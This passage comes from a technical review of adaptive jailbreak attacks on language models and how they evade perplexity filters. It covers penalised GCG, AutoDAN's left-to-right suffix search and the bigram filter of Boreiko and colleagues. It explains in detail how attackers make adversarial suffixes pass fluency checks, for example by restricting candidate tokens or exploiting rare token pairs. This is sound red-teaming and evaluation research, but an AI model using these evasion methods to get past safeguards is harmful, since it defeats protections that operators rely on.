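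A rough estimate for the whole-prompt filter is less favourable to the defence than the paper's conclusion. Nearly all the 20-token prompts passed that filter at a weight of 0.1. Ten-token prompts probably passed at least as easily, and if so, the attack succeeded about half the time with the filter in place. If the 52% is an average over Vicuna and Guanaco, where ordinary GCG averaged 87.5% without a filter, the attack recovered about 59% of that rate.

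However, not all of that comes from adaptation. The ASR column counts successes regardless of the filter, and it rose by 20 points when the suffix was shortened from 20 tokens to 10. The shorter suffix made the penalised attack stronger as well as harder to detect. Separating the two effects would require running the ten-token attack without the penalty, and the paper doesn't report such a run.

Jain and colleagues also tried other window lengths between 2 and 20 tokens, and found that the filter's detection rate depended heavily on the lengths of both the window and the suffix. A 10-token window was best on average over the three suffix lengths, but an operator choosing a window doesn't know which suffix length an attacker will use.

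### The filter or the search

The attack was adaptive by the usual definition, since Jain and colleagues built it after finalising the filter and used their knowledge of how the filter works. It was still a weak attack, and the best evidence is in the first two rows of the table. A 20-token suffix can contain any successful ten-token suffix plus ten harmless words, and some choice of those words would probably keep the suffix working. A good optimiser should therefore do about as well with 20 tokens as with 10, but this one did much worse with 20.

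Jain and colleagues explain why this can happen. Allowing a larger change to an image takes no extra computation and can only help the attacker. In text, however, each extra token multiplies the number of possible suffixes, while the number the attacker can test stays the same. GCG's 512 trials per step come to about 51 per position for a ten-token suffix and 26 for a 20-token one.

The penalty makes the search harder still because GCG changes one token at a time. Suppose two neighbouring gibberish tokens each have a negative log-probability of 9, and a common two-word phrase in their place would score 8 and 1. Replacing both would halve the total from 18 to 9. But if only the first word is replaced, the gibberish after it may score 10, leaving the total at 18. If only the second is replaced, the new word may still score 9 because it follows gibberish. Neither swap alone lowers the total,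 so the penalty doesn't lead the search to make either. The fixed length also makes the search harder, because the program can't insert a word to complete a phrase without removing another.

The two terms also often favour different tokens. Carlini and Wagner's attack on images searched for a suitable weight automatically, whereas Jain and colleagues tried a short list of fixed weights. Their list had only two values between 0.05 and 0.6, although the increase in the attack's original loss that the search will accept for a given gain in fluency grows more than twentyfold over that range. A better weight could easily lie between the values they tried, or differ from one request to the next.

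The same optimiser, GCG, did better with a single objective. Another defence in the paper has a language model paraphrase each prompt before the chatbot receives it, which usually destroys the adversarial suffix. In a demonstration, Jain and colleagues used GCG to find an input that made the paraphrasing model reproduce such a suffix exactly. They concluded that existing optimisers seemed capable of attacking the paraphrasing defence but not the perplexity filter. The input to the paraphrasing model didn't have to be fluent, because no filter checked it.

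A low success rate could therefore mean that hardly any prompts both pass the filter and break the model, or that many do but this search cannot find them. Either would produce the falling curve that Jain and colleagues observed, and trying more weights with the same optimiser wouldn't distinguish them. The first explanation is unlikely, because people had already written fluent jailbreaks by hand, and the classifier of Alon and Kamfonas missed all 23 in its test set. It was still uncertain in 2023 whether a program could find such prompts.

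Later perplexity penalties worked better with other search methods. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) describes an attack on Llama-3-8B whose loss includes a perplexity penalty. Under a perplexity filter, the attack succeeded on 85.42% of requests with the penalty and 16.67% without it. Removing the penalty also raised the self-perplexity of the attack's prompts from 78 to 949. Both runs used the same optimiser, so the penalty accounts for the difference. The success rates can't be compared directly with those from the 2023 experiments, which used a different filter and target model, but a perplexity penalty evidently doesn't have to ruin an attack.

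A stronger optimiser can create a different problem for the attacker. *FLRT* reports that a search with such a penalty may find text that has low perplexity under the attacked model but makes no sense to a person, or may repeat the same few tokens. One nonsensical prompt had a perplexity of only 17.6 under Llama-2-7B. Such a prompt would pass a self-perplexity filter on that model, but might not pass a filter that uses another model. To address these problems, *FLRT* averages the penalty over several models and adds a second penalty for repetition.

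### The case for limiting the attacker's budget

Jain and colleagues deliberately gave their adapted attacks no more computation than Zou and colleagues had used. They argue that computation is the realistic limit for attacks on chatbots, because no person inspects the prompt before the model answers it, and the attacker can write almost anything that fits in the model's context. They see little sense in applying the usual limit from research on images, which restricts how far the attacker may change the picture so that a person won't notice.

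They estimate that GCG needs five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images, and they consider a defence valuable if it greatly increases the computation an attacker needs. Researchers also need some limit on computation to simulate an attacker at all.

They make a similar case for assuming the attacker knows less. An attacker with full access to a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing, and then doesn't need a suffix. They therefore treat robustness to a fully informed attacker as an aspiration, and recommend concentrating on attackers who cannot see key parts of the system. They point out that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID get much of their security from secret parameters.

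The argument supports reporting how much computing an attack uses, but it is a poor reason to stop at one particular amount. Zhou and colleagues needed about 60 hours on a single graphics processor for a GCG run on Llama-2-7B, which a determined attacker could easily manage. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) takes nearly the opposite position, that a defence is robust only if the strongest human attackers with large computing budgets can't reliably get past it. It criticises evaluations that run generic attacks such as GCG on small computing budgets. Attackers can also reuse existing prompts. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, by Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, adopts the idea of a computing budget and credits Jain and colleagues with it, but acknowledges that a prompt copied from a list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as using no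 computing.

Because the 2023 experiments used a fixed number of steps, they don't show whether success would have risen with more steps. A steady rise would have been clear evidence that the search was the bottleneck.

### What the paper concluded and what readers took from it

Jain and colleagues wrote that the filter succeeds even against an informed attacker, and added in brackets that this holds "with currently available optimizers". They also called filtering alone heavy-handed because it blocks ordinary prompts. The windowed filter's resistance to the penalised attack depended on a threshold that few operators could accept. At that threshold, the filter blocked about 9% of ordinary instructions on average, and 15% for Vicuna and 16% for Guanaco, the two models used to optimise the suffixes.

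Some later papers repeated the conclusion without limiting it to the optimiser tested. Jain and colleagues had written that the optimiser was unable to achieve both low perplexity and jailbreaking. Zhou and colleagues quote a slightly altered version of this as a finding about optimised jailbreaks in general, "at least for well-aligned models like the Llama-2 family", although the original experiment with the penalty did not attack Llama-2. They had also failed to break Llama-2 themselves with the readable attack of Zhu and colleagues, but that too is the failure of a particular search. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) cites Jain and colleagues more cautiously, as an example of a filter working against GCG.

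Boreiko and colleagues are harsher, saying that although Jain and colleagues were the only earlier group to build adaptive attacks against perplexity filters, the low success rates created "a false sense of security". They object that the attacks did badly even on Vicuna-7B, and that the work concentrated on models without safety tuning. Ordinary GCG broke Vicuna on 79% of requests, so when an adapted version fails on such an easy target, without safety tuning, the adaptation is probably at fault. Their own attack, adapted from PRS, later succeeded on 62% of requests to Llama-2-7B under a windowed self-perplexity filter, although they set the filter's threshold to let through 99.9% of ordinary text.

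The criticism is fair to the headline result but less fair to the paper as a whole. In their abstract, Jain and colleagues blamed that result on the weakness of text optimisers, and in the discussion they wrote that this weakness "may rapidly change in the future. Or it may not." One of them, Jonas Geiping, also co-authored the later criticism. The last of their open questions, which they considered the most important, was whether anyone could build a much more effective optimiser for text. In October 2023, Zhu and colleagues proposed one that drops the fixed-length suffix, and compared it with a penalised version of GCG.

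## AutoDAN, 2023: writing a readable suffix one token at a time

Penalised GCG searches for fluent text by swapping tokens in a string of fixed length, a method poorly suited to producing it. The AutoDAN attack of Zhu and colleagues also optimises for a compliant opening to the model's reply and a predictable suffix, but it writes the suffix from left to right, as a chatbot writes a reply.

### Why the order matters

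The log-probability of a suffix is a sum with one term per token, and each term depends on all the tokens before it. Replacing the first token of a 20-token suffix therefore changes all 20 terms, while replacing the last changes only one. Appending a token adds one term and leaves the others unchanged.

Suppose a suffix contains the words "answer in plain English", and replacing "plain" with "bullet" would help the attack. To use invented figures, "plain" and "bullet" both have a negative log-probability of 3 after "answer in", but "English" has a value of 1 after "plain" and 12 after "bullet". The swap raises the total for the two words from 4 to 15, so a perplexity penalty will usually rule it out. "Bullet points" would be as fluent as "plain English", but a search can't reach it by changing only one word. A left-to-right search chooses "bullet" before it chooses the next word, so it can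 then add "points", which has a negative log-probability of perhaps 0.2.

The drawback is that AutoDAN never revises a token once it has moved on, whereas GCG can go back and change any position. AutoDAN also measures each token's effect on the target opening using only the suffix written so far, so the first word of a phrase that helps only when complete shows no benefit.

### Two selections with a joint score

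To add a token, the program puts a random one at the new position and improves it over a few rounds. Call the prompt so far $s$, a token from the vocabulary $v$ and the target opening $x^{\star}$. The first selection ranks the whole vocabulary by

$$w_1\, g_v + \log p(v \mid s)$$

Here $g_v$ is the gradient's estimate of how much token $v$ would raise the log-probability of the target opening, and $\log p(v \mid s)$ is high if $v$ reads naturally at that point. The weight $w_1$ is 3. The program keeps the 512 best tokens and runs the model on each to compute an exact score:

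$$w_2 \log p(x^{\star} \mid s, v) + \log p(v \mid s)$$

with $w_2 = 100$. It then draws one of them at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely, and starts the next round from there. When the same token comes out on top twice, the program moves to the next position. This takes about four rounds per token.

The penalised GCG that Zhu and colleagues ran considers fluency later than AutoDAN does, applying the perplexity term only when the program tests shortlisted candidates exactly. The program chooses that shortlist using the gradient alone, so it often contains no readable token for the penalty to favour. Removing the fluency term from AutoDAN's first selection had a similar effect. The perplexity of its suffixes on Vicuna-7B rose above 100, compared with an average of 12 for the standard version in the main experiment.

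Zhu and colleagues ran penalised GCG with a range of penalty weights and found none that made its suffixes both as readable and as successful as AutoDAN's. AutoDAN doesn't weight fluency especially heavily. In its second score, one unit of a token's log-probability counts for a hundredth as much as one unit of the target's log-probability. The equivalent ratio for penalised GCG at a weight of 0.1 is one ninth, or about 1 in 180 for each token if the penalty is averaged over 20 tokens. The per-token weights therefore differ, roughly, by a factor of less than two.

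### Steering where the text leaves a choice

The second score also adjusts to how much freedom the text allows, which is large after "by" and almost none after "by inject". Because the program draws tokens in proportion to the exponential of the score, a token's chance is proportional to

$$p(v \mid s)\; p(x^{\star} \mid s, v)^{w_2}$$

With $w_2 = 1$, this would be Bayes' rule, and the program would draw the next token from the model's own distribution, given that the reply begins with the target opening. Raising the second factor to the hundredth power magnifies small differences. If one token makes the target opening 2.1% more likely than another does, its chance of being drawn, relative to the other's, is multiplied by about eight.

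The figures below are invented and assume only four possible tokens. The attack term multiplies the tokens' chances by the same factors in both situations.

| Candidate | Factor from the attack term | Many natural options: before → after | One natural option: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 30% → 9% | 97% → 88% |
| B | 2 | 26% → 16% | 1% → 2% |
| C | 8 | 23% → 56% | 1% → 7% |
| D | 3 | 21% → 19% | 1% → 3% |

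The attack term makes C the most likely choice when all four tokens read naturally. If only A does, the term has little effect, so the program usually writes A and the attack has to advance at a later token. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, adding the attack term replaced four of the five top-ranked tokens where there were many readable options, but only one where there were few. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, make the same observation in terms of entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the next token. When entropy is high, an attacker has more plausible tokens to choose from.

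The score doesn't guarantee fluency, because AutoDAN can still write an unlikely token if it helps the attack enough. A token that made the target opening 7% more likely would have a factor of nearly 1,000, and in the right-hand column AutoDAN would choose it about nine times in ten despite its probability of 1%.

### The filter test

Zhu and colleagues used Vicuna-13B to compute the perplexity of only the suffix, given the request before it. They set the threshold at 884, which flagged 10% of more than 20,000 ordinary prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations. The attacks ran on Vicuna-7B, Guanaco-7B and Pythia-12B. In the main experiment, each run produced one suffix meant to work for 25 AdvBench requests, and the researchers tested it on 25 others. All three attacks had 500 steps with 512 trials each. The table gives averages over five runs, with success measured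 on the 25 new requests.

| Model | Attack | ASR, no filter | ASR under the filter | Suffix perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Request alone | 4.0% | 4.0% | – |
| | GCG | 96.4% | 0% | 287,884 |
| | Penalised GCG | 86.9% | 21.1% | 1,143 |
| | AutoDAN | 88.0% | 88.0% | 12 |
| Guanaco-7B | Request alone | 28.0% | 28.0% | – |
| | GCG | 96.0% | 0% | 615,979 |
| | Penalised GCG | 87.2% | 69.6% | 287 |
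| | AutoDAN | 89.3% | 89.3% | 42 |
| Pythia-12B | Request alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | – |
| | GCG | 100% | 0% | 8,603 |
| | Penalised GCG | 94.0% | 78.7% | 484 |
| | AutoDAN | 95.5% | 95.5% | 63 |

The filter stopped none of AutoDAN's successes on any model. With the filter in place, AutoDAN's success rate was 67 points higher than penalised GCG's on Vicuna, but only 20 points higher on Guanaco and 17 on Pythia. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the last two models are easier to jailbreak. Pythia complies with 84% of the requests even without a suffix. AutoDAN added only 11.5 points to that, and penalised GCG did worse under the filter than no attack. Pythia's results are therefore little use for comparing attacks.

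Zhu and colleagues also judged success by matching refusal phrases, so their success rates are probably somewhat too high. When they labelled 200 of Vicuna's replies to AutoDAN prompts by hand, they judged 86% to be real successes, compared with 97% by phrase matching. An error of that size is too small to explain the 67-point gap.

Lowering the threshold would not have helped much. The median ordinary prompt had a perplexity of 126, ten times that of AutoDAN's suffixes for Vicuna. The filter would have had to flag over 90% of ordinary prompts to bring the attack's success rate below 60%. Zhu and colleagues concluded that no perplexity filter can effectively defend against AutoDAN.

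That conclusion is too broad because the evidence covers only one type of filter, which averaged over the whole suffix and took its probabilities from a larger version of one of the attacked models. The suffixes written with Guanaco and Pythia had a higher perplexity under Vicuna-13B but were still far below the threshold, so the fluency evidently carries over from one model to another. Llama-2-7B-Chat is a more serious exception. At the usual weight, suffixes written for one request succeeded on only 11.3% of new requests. Raising $w_2$ to 150 increased this to 35.0%, but also raised the average perplexity from 225 to 769, with a standard deviation of 576. Some of those suffixes must have been above 884, and Zhu and colleagues give no success rate under the filter for this model. AutoDAN still did better on this model than penalised GCG, which never succeeded and whose suffixes had an average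 perplexity of nearly 17,000.

### How weak was penalised GCG?

The 21% for penalised GCG on Vicuna depends heavily on the threshold Zhu and colleagues used. The attack's suffixes had an average perplexity of 1,143, not far above the threshold of 884. About a quarter of its successes passed the filter. If the same share of its suffixes passed, those that failed can't have averaged much more than 1,500. An operator who couldn't accept flagging one ordinary prompt in ten would need a higher threshold, which would let more of these suffixes through but leave AutoDAN's 88% unchanged.

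Scoring the suffix alone also made the filter stricter than one an operator could easily run, because the operator doesn't know where the request ends and the suffix begins. If a request with a perplexity of 55 is followed by a suffix of the same length with a perplexity of 1,143, the whole prompt has a perplexity of about 250, which would pass easily. This fits Jain and colleagues' earlier finding that nearly all penalised prompts passed a whole-prompt filter.

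Each GCG run also produced hundreds of intermediate suffixes, and Zhu and colleagues kept the one with the highest success on the training requests. An attacker who knew about the filter would have kept the most successful one that passed it. This could have raised penalised GCG's result without changing its search, but would have made no difference to AutoDAN, whose suffixes already passed.

The gap was smaller when each suffix had to work only for the request it was written for. Under the filter, penalised GCG succeeded in three of five runs (60%) on each of Vicuna and Guanaco and in all five on Pythia, while AutoDAN succeeded in every run on all three models. (The published table also gives plain GCG 44% under the filter on Vicuna in this test, which looks like a copying error, since five runs on one request should give a multiple of 20%.) Someone who wants an answer to one particular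 request would care more about these figures than about the 21% and 88%.

Both attacks had the same number of trials, but GCG's suffixes were fixed at 20 tokens, while AutoDAN's could keep growing and usually reached their highest success within 50. Jain and colleagues had found that penalised GCG succeeded more often with ten tokens than with 20, so testing it at one fixed length may understate how often it can succeed.

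### Adaptation or a better search

Zhu and colleagues designed AutoDAN after both of the 2023 papers on perplexity filters had appeared, and one of its stated purposes was to get past such filters. Both of its selection steps include the quantity that the filter measures. It is therefore reasonable to call the attack adaptive, as Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) do in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* when they use it against a perplexity filter that protects an agent.

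However, AutoDAN's search does not use the filter's threshold or its decisions on prompts, and it takes its probabilities from the attacked model rather than the filter's model. It would produce the same suffix with a threshold of 884, a threshold of 100 or no filter. On Vicuna, the suffixes had about a seventieth of the perplexity that the filter allowed. An attack fitted to this filter could have given up some of that fluency for more success, for instance by raising $w_2$.

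Readability also helps the attack when there is no filter to evade. Zhu and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna, each for a single request, and then tried them on new requests. AutoDAN's suffixes worked on 77.6% of these and GCG's on 44.0%. The researchers also sent suffixes written on Vicuna to GPT-3.5, which had no perplexity filter. AutoDAN's jailbroke the model 66.1% of the time and GCG's 16.7%. These results would have been a good reason to build AutoDAN even without perplexity filters.

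AutoDAN is best described as filter-aware in a weak sense, because its design relies on knowing what kind of property the filter measures. Penalised GCG relies on the same knowledge, and it too uses a fixed weight and no threshold, so the rise from 21% to 88% can't come from knowing more about the filter. It doesn't come from greater attack strength in the main test either, since without a filter AutoDAN succeeded about as often as penalised GCG on Vicuna and less often than the original GCG. AutoDAN's search was better at reaching both goals with one suffix, and Jain and colleagues had blamed their own result on a search that did this poorly.

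It is unclear how much of the 88% depends on the fluency term and how much on the rest of the method. The missing test is a filter-blind version of AutoDAN, the same left-to-right search with the fluency term, $\log p(v \mid s)$, removed from both selections. It would need to use the same number of steps and the same suffix lengths as the full attack, and be tested with and without the filter. If it succeeded on about 88% of requests without the filter and almost none with it, the fluency term would account for nearly all of AutoDAN's success under the filter. If it did much worse than 88% even without the filter, the term would also be making the attack stronger. Zhu and colleagues removed the term from the first selection only, and the resulting perplexity of "higher than 100" doesn't show whether those suffixes would have passed the filter at 884.

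Without that run, we cannot calculate AutoDAN's recovered share. Dividing its 88.0% by the original GCG's 96.4% gives 91%, but that compares two different searches. Penalised GCG has a suitable baseline, and it recovered 22% of the lost success on Vicuna and 73% on Guanaco. The attack, penalty weight and filter threshold were the same for both models.

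## The bigram filter: allowing only tokens that pass

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, October 2024) treats the threshold that decides whether a prompt passes as a hard limit. It defines a filter simple enough to check by hand and adapts five existing attacks to produce only prompts that pass this filter. Penalised GCG and the AutoDAN attack of Zhu and colleagues do not use the threshold.

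The paper presents the filter mainly as a threat model, a rule about which prompts count as valid attacks. Published jailbreak attacks differ greatly in how fluent their output is and how much computation they use, so their success rates are hard to compare. Boreiko and colleagues wanted to compare the attacks under one limit on fluency, much as image researchers compare attacks under one limit on how much each pixel may change.

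### Counting pairs of tokens

The filter takes its probabilities from Dolma, an open collection of web pages, program code, books, scientific papers and Reddit posts. Boreiko and colleagues split a trillion-token subset of it with the tokeniser of Llama 2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and counted how often each token directly follows each other token. Such a pair of neighbours is called a bigram. The probability of token $b$ after token $a$ is

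$$P(b \mid a) = \frac{C(ab) + 1}{C(a) + 32{,}000}$$

where $C(ab)$ is the number of times the pair occurs and $C(a)$ the number of times the first token does. The added one in the numerator is known as add-one smoothing. Without it, a pair missing from Dolma would have a probability of zero and an infinite perplexity, and a single new combination of words would get a prompt blocked. The 32,000 in the denominator keeps the probabilities of all possible next tokens adding up to one.

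The filter slides a window of eight tokens along the prompt, one token at a time. Eight tokens contain seven adjacent pairs, and the window's bigram perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}_2(x_{1:8}) = \left(\prod_{i=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(x_i \mid x_{i-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

The filter blocks a prompt if the bigram perplexity of any window exceeds 38,276. Boreiko and colleagues chose this threshold so that 99.9% of natural text passes. They call this pass rate the true positive rate (TPR) because they treat natural text as the positive class. Papers on detecting attacks usually use the term for the share of attacks caught, so it is easy to mistake the 99.9% for a detection rate.

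The threshold blocks one natural text in a thousand, while those in the 2023 experiments blocked about one ordinary prompt in ten. The two rates are for different kinds of text, but the filter with the lower rate is clearly closer to one an operator could run.

### Why pairs, and why no neural network

A table of counts gives a prompt the same score whichever chatbot receives it. With self-perplexity, each model applies its own filter, so an attack may do worse on one model than on another because of safer training or because of a stricter filter. The paper's abstract lists three advantages over perplexity from a neural model: the score doesn't depend on the attacked model, it comes from counts rather than learned parameters, and people can interpret it. If the filter blocks a prompt, an analyst can find the token pair responsible and look up how often it occurs in Dolma and in which kind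 of text.

The score also takes little compute, which matters as much to the attacker as to the operator. *Broken-Token* (2025), which proposes a different filter based on the number of characters per token, describes the bigram model as a lookup table.

Sequences longer than two tokens would capture more of what makes text natural, but even Dolma's trillion tokens are too few to count them well. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion pairs, so each possible pair occurs nearly a thousand times in Dolma on average, though very unevenly. The same vocabulary allows about 33 trillion sequences of three tokens, and at most about 3% of those could occur in Dolma even once.

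Smoothing distorts the probabilities more when the filter uses longer sequences, because each sequence occurs less often. Suppose a token occurs 30 million times and a particular token follows it 9 million times. The formula correctly gives a probability of 30%, and a token that never follows it gets about one in 30 million. Now suppose the filter looks at the previous two tokens, a pair that occurs 1,000 times, and the same next token follows 300 times. The true share is still 30%, but the smoothed probability is 301/33,000, or 0.9%, and a token that never follows the pair gets one in 33,000. The natural continuation was 9 million times as likely as an unseen one when the filter looked at one previous token, but is only 301 times as likely when it looks at two. More elaborate smoothing would reduce the problem but make the filter more complicated.

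### What the rule lets through

The rule is easier to follow in logarithms. Each pair's score is the base-10 logarithm of one over its probability, so a pair with a probability of one in a thousand scores 3. A perplexity of 38,276 corresponds to an average score of 4.58, so a window passes if its seven scores total at most about 32.1.

The threshold is lenient enough that the window would pass even if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely at every position, since each pair would then score 4.51. Gibberish fails because many of its pairs are far less likely than that. An average token occurs about 31 million times in a trillion tokens, so a pair that starts with such a token and never occurs in Dolma scores 7.5. If the first token makes up 1% of the text, an unseen pair scores 10.

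Seven unseen pairs at 7.5 each would total 52.5, well over the limit. But three total only 22.5, which leaves 9.6 for the other four pairs, or 2.4 each. A pair scores 2.4 if its second token follows the first about once in 250 times, which is not unusual in ordinary prose. A window can therefore contain three pairs that never appear in a trillion tokens of text, as long as the other four are fairly common. Even four unseen pairs would fit if the other three each had a probability of about one in five.

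A common pair can offset only other pairs in the same eight-token window, so the attacker has to scatter common pairs throughout the suffix.

An attack can also pass the filter by using token pairs whose first token is rare. If the first token occurs at most 6,276 times in Dolma, the denominator of the formula is at most 38,276, and the pair scores no more than the permitted average whatever the second token is, even if the pair is unseen. The most likely candidates are characters from scripts that seldom appear in mostly English text.

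The adapted attacks used this freedom. According to the paper's abstract, effective attacks exploit infrequent pairs, which are either absent from real text or typical of sources such as Reddit or program code. Their prompts stay within the limit but don't read like prose. The filter also can't detect whether a sentence makes sense, because it checks only adjacent tokens. A string of common pairs such as "at the end of the same way to be" would pass easily.

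### Restricting GCG's candidates

A natural place for an attacker to apply such a limit is the shortlist of replacement tokens that GCG draws up from the gradient at each step. *TAO-Attack* (2026) explains that GCG's ranking depends on how a candidate's vector differs from the current token's in direction and size. The ranking does not account for how well the candidate fits the neighbouring tokens.

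In Boreiko and colleagues' version, GCG draws this shortlist only from tokens that would keep the prompt under the threshold. The gradient still ranks the remaining tokens, and the loss doesn't change, so there is no fluency term with a weight to tune.

An invented example shows how this differs from filtering finished prompts and from adding a penalty. Suppose the search is about to replace one token in the middle of a suffix. The new token will form a pair with each of its two neighbours, and the other five pairs in the window total 20. Suppose also, for simplicity, that only this window is close to the limit of 32.1.

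| Candidate | Fall in the attack's loss | Score of the two new pairs | Window total | Under the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| teapot | 0.9 | 15.0 | 35.0 | fail |
| violin | 0.8 | 13.5 | 33.5 | fail |
| ladder | 0.6 | 11.5 | 31.5 | pass |
| garden | 0.3 | 8.0 | 28.0 | pass |
| water | 0.1 | 5.0 | 25.0 | pass |

If the attacker filters only finished prompts, the search chooses "teapot" because it lowers the loss most, and this puts the window over the limit. A later swap might bring the window back under the limit by chance, but the search doesn't favour such swaps. After hundreds of steps, the finished prompt will probably contain several windows that are over the limit.

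With a penalty, the search chooses the candidate that maximizes the fall in loss minus $\lambda$ times the window total. If $\lambda$ is below 0.067, this is still "teapot". Between 0.067 and 0.082 it is "violin", which also fails. Above 0.082 it is "water", which passes by a wide margin but barely helps the attack. No value of $\lambda$ makes the search choose "ladder", the most useful candidate that passes.

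With other figures, some weight would work. If the penalty applied only to the excess over 32.1, like Carlini and Wagner's term for images, the attack would select "ladder" at any weight above about 0.14, but the attacker would need to know the threshold to write that penalty.

Candidate restriction removes "teapot" and "violin" before the search compares anything, and "ladder" wins.

The restriction matters most when it comes before the ranking, because otherwise tokens that fail the filter can fill the shortlist. Suppose the shortlist has two places. If GCG ranks first and checks afterwards, it shortlists "teapot" and "violin", discards both and has nothing left to try at that position. If it checks first, it shortlists "ladder" and "garden". Penalised GCG, as Zhu and colleagues ran it, had the same weakness as ranking first.

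Because GCG changes one token per step, a prompt that passes at the start will pass at every later step. An attack that changed several tokens at once would have to check them together. If a window is 4 points below the threshold, two swaps that each add 3 points would pass separately but fail together.

The attacker can check every candidate in advance only because the bigram filter requires so little computation. A 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000 allow 640,000 single swaps. Each swap creates at most two new pairs, so the program needs no more than about 1.3 million table lookups and some addition. If the filter used a neural network, scoring the same swaps exactly would take up to 640,000 model runs per step, 1,250 times as many as GCG's usual 512. An attacker would then have to check a smaller sample or estimate the scores. The success of candidate restriction against the bigram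 filter therefore doesn't guarantee equal success against a neural filter with the same benign pass rate.

Restriction also has a drawback: the search can't pass through a prompt that the filter would block on its way to one that it would accept, as it can under a penalty. If replacing a two-word phrase would help but the half-finished version exceeds the limit, the search can't make the replacement by single swaps. The lenient threshold reduces this problem, since most windows of ordinary text can hold one or two strange pairs midway through a change without exceeding the limit. With a threshold that blocked one prompt in ten, the search would get stuck more often.

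### Random search under the filter

PRS changes a few neighbouring tokens at random and keeps the change if the loss falls, so it has no gradient or shortlist to restrict. Boreiko and colleagues also required the altered prompt to pass the filter.

This would guarantee a valid prompt, but it could waste a lot of computation. If one random token in ten fitted at a given position, three neighbouring tokens chosen independently would all fit about once in a thousand tries. The adapted attack therefore takes its proposals from common pairs, which are much more likely to pass, so more of the computation goes to changes that the search can use.

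Searching a smaller set of tokens does not always weaken an attack. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* describes how Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, who designed PRS, had already used this idea in a competition to find secret trigger strings planted in five language models. They compared the models' internal vectors for each token and kept only the tokens whose vectors had changed suspiciously. This cut the candidates from 32,001 to between 33 and 62 for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. Random search over the remaining tokens won the competition. The restriction helped because those tokens were likely to appear in the triggers. Favouring common token pairs only makes a suffix more likely to pass the filter, so an attacker may still lose some effective suffixes.

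Whoever adapts the attack must first find a template and an initial suffix that pass the filter. The search changes only the suffix, so if a window in the middle of the template is over the limit, the search cannot fix it and will reject every proposal.

A poor initial suffix can weaken an attack even without a filter. When Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B with their template and random search, they succeeded on 50% of requests. They reached 100% by starting the search from a suffix that had worked on an easier request. If an attacker had to discard such a suffix because it failed the filter, the attack would lose much of its strength before the search began.

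### Where the check enters the other three attacks

Boreiko and colleagues also adapted three attacks that produce more fluent text. In PAIR, a second language model writes whole jailbreak prompts and revises them based on the target's replies, and the check applies to these prompts. Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to recombine handwritten jailbreaks, and the check applies to the variants it selects among. BEAST extends a suffix one token at a time while keeping several of the best partial versions, and the check applies to the tokens it may add next.

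All five adapted attacks are filter-aware in a stronger sense than Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN, because they use the filter's own counts, window and threshold. But the check affects some of them much more than others. It rules out a large share of the tokens that GCG would otherwise select. PAIR's prompts are ordinary sentences, most of which should pass anyway, so the adapted version may behave almost exactly like the original. When an adapted attack succeeds under the filter, the adaptation may therefore have contributed a great deal or almost nothing.

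### Several tries, and who gets them

Boreiko and colleagues tried several variants of these designs and reported the best, and they improved their version of PRS after talking to its designers. The two groups evidently knew each other's work well, since the PRS paper thanks Valentyn Boreiko for proofreading and comments.

An adaptive attack includes this kind of effort, since an attacker who wants to get past a filter will keep trying after the first version fails. Carlini and Wagner also needed a second loss function to beat one of the image detectors they tested.

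The amount of care that goes into adapting an attack is hard to standardise. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) notes that adapting attacks by hand is laborious and limited by the expert's knowledge. It describes a tool that automatically searches for suitable attacks on image classifiers. On 10 of 24 defences, the tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks fixed in advance, and on the rest it did about as well or better. This qualifies the claim by Tramèr and colleagues that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, at least for defences similar to those the designers used to build the tool. No comparable tool produced the attacks on the bigram filter, so their quality depends on the people who adapted them.

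Trying several variants is harmless, and even desirable, if the aim is to measure how well the filter holds up. Athalye and colleagues recommend running many attacks and taking the best result for each input. Suppose one variant succeeds on 60 of 100 requests and another on 50, with 35 in common. The better variant scores 60%, but an attacker who can run both succeeds on 75%, so reporting only the better variant would understate the danger.

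Ranking attacks needs more care, because an attack with more variants has more chances to score well by luck. Suppose five variants all have a true success rate of 50% and a researcher tests each on 100 requests. If the results are independent, the best of the five will score about 56% on average by chance, while an equally strong attack with only one variant will average 50%. Variants of one attack usually succeed and fail on many of the same requests, which makes the gap smaller. Choosing the variant on one set of requests and testing it on another would remove this part of the bias.

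Expert knowledge can make a much larger difference than chance, and fresh requests don't correct for it. Andriushchenko and colleagues, for example, attacked R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG. Their usual template, with random search and a transferred suffix, succeeded on 12% of requests. They suspected that the model had learned to refuse prompts with that structure, so they switched to a template built around an example for the model to imitate. The new template succeeded on 90% without search and 100% with it. The best earlier result they list is 61%, for a method that uses another language model to write its prompts, though that result used different requests and a different judge. Someone less familiar with PRS might have stopped at 12% and ranked it far below the other method.

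The same concern applies to the main comparison in Boreiko and colleagues' paper, in which attacks that optimise tokens clearly outperform those that use a language model to write prompts. PRS is in the first group and benefited from its designers' advice. If PAIR received less attention, that explains part of the gap between them. The finding that a well-adapted attack can get past the filter doesn't depend on how much attention PAIR received.

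Unequal effort can also distort the recovered share, which compares two versions of the same attack. If a researcher improves the filter-aware version over several rounds but runs the filter-blind one with its published settings, some of the improvements, such as a better starting suffix, might have helped even without a filter. The researcher can check by giving the filter-blind version the same improvements and testing both again.

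## The bigram filter: how much is adaptation and how much is strength

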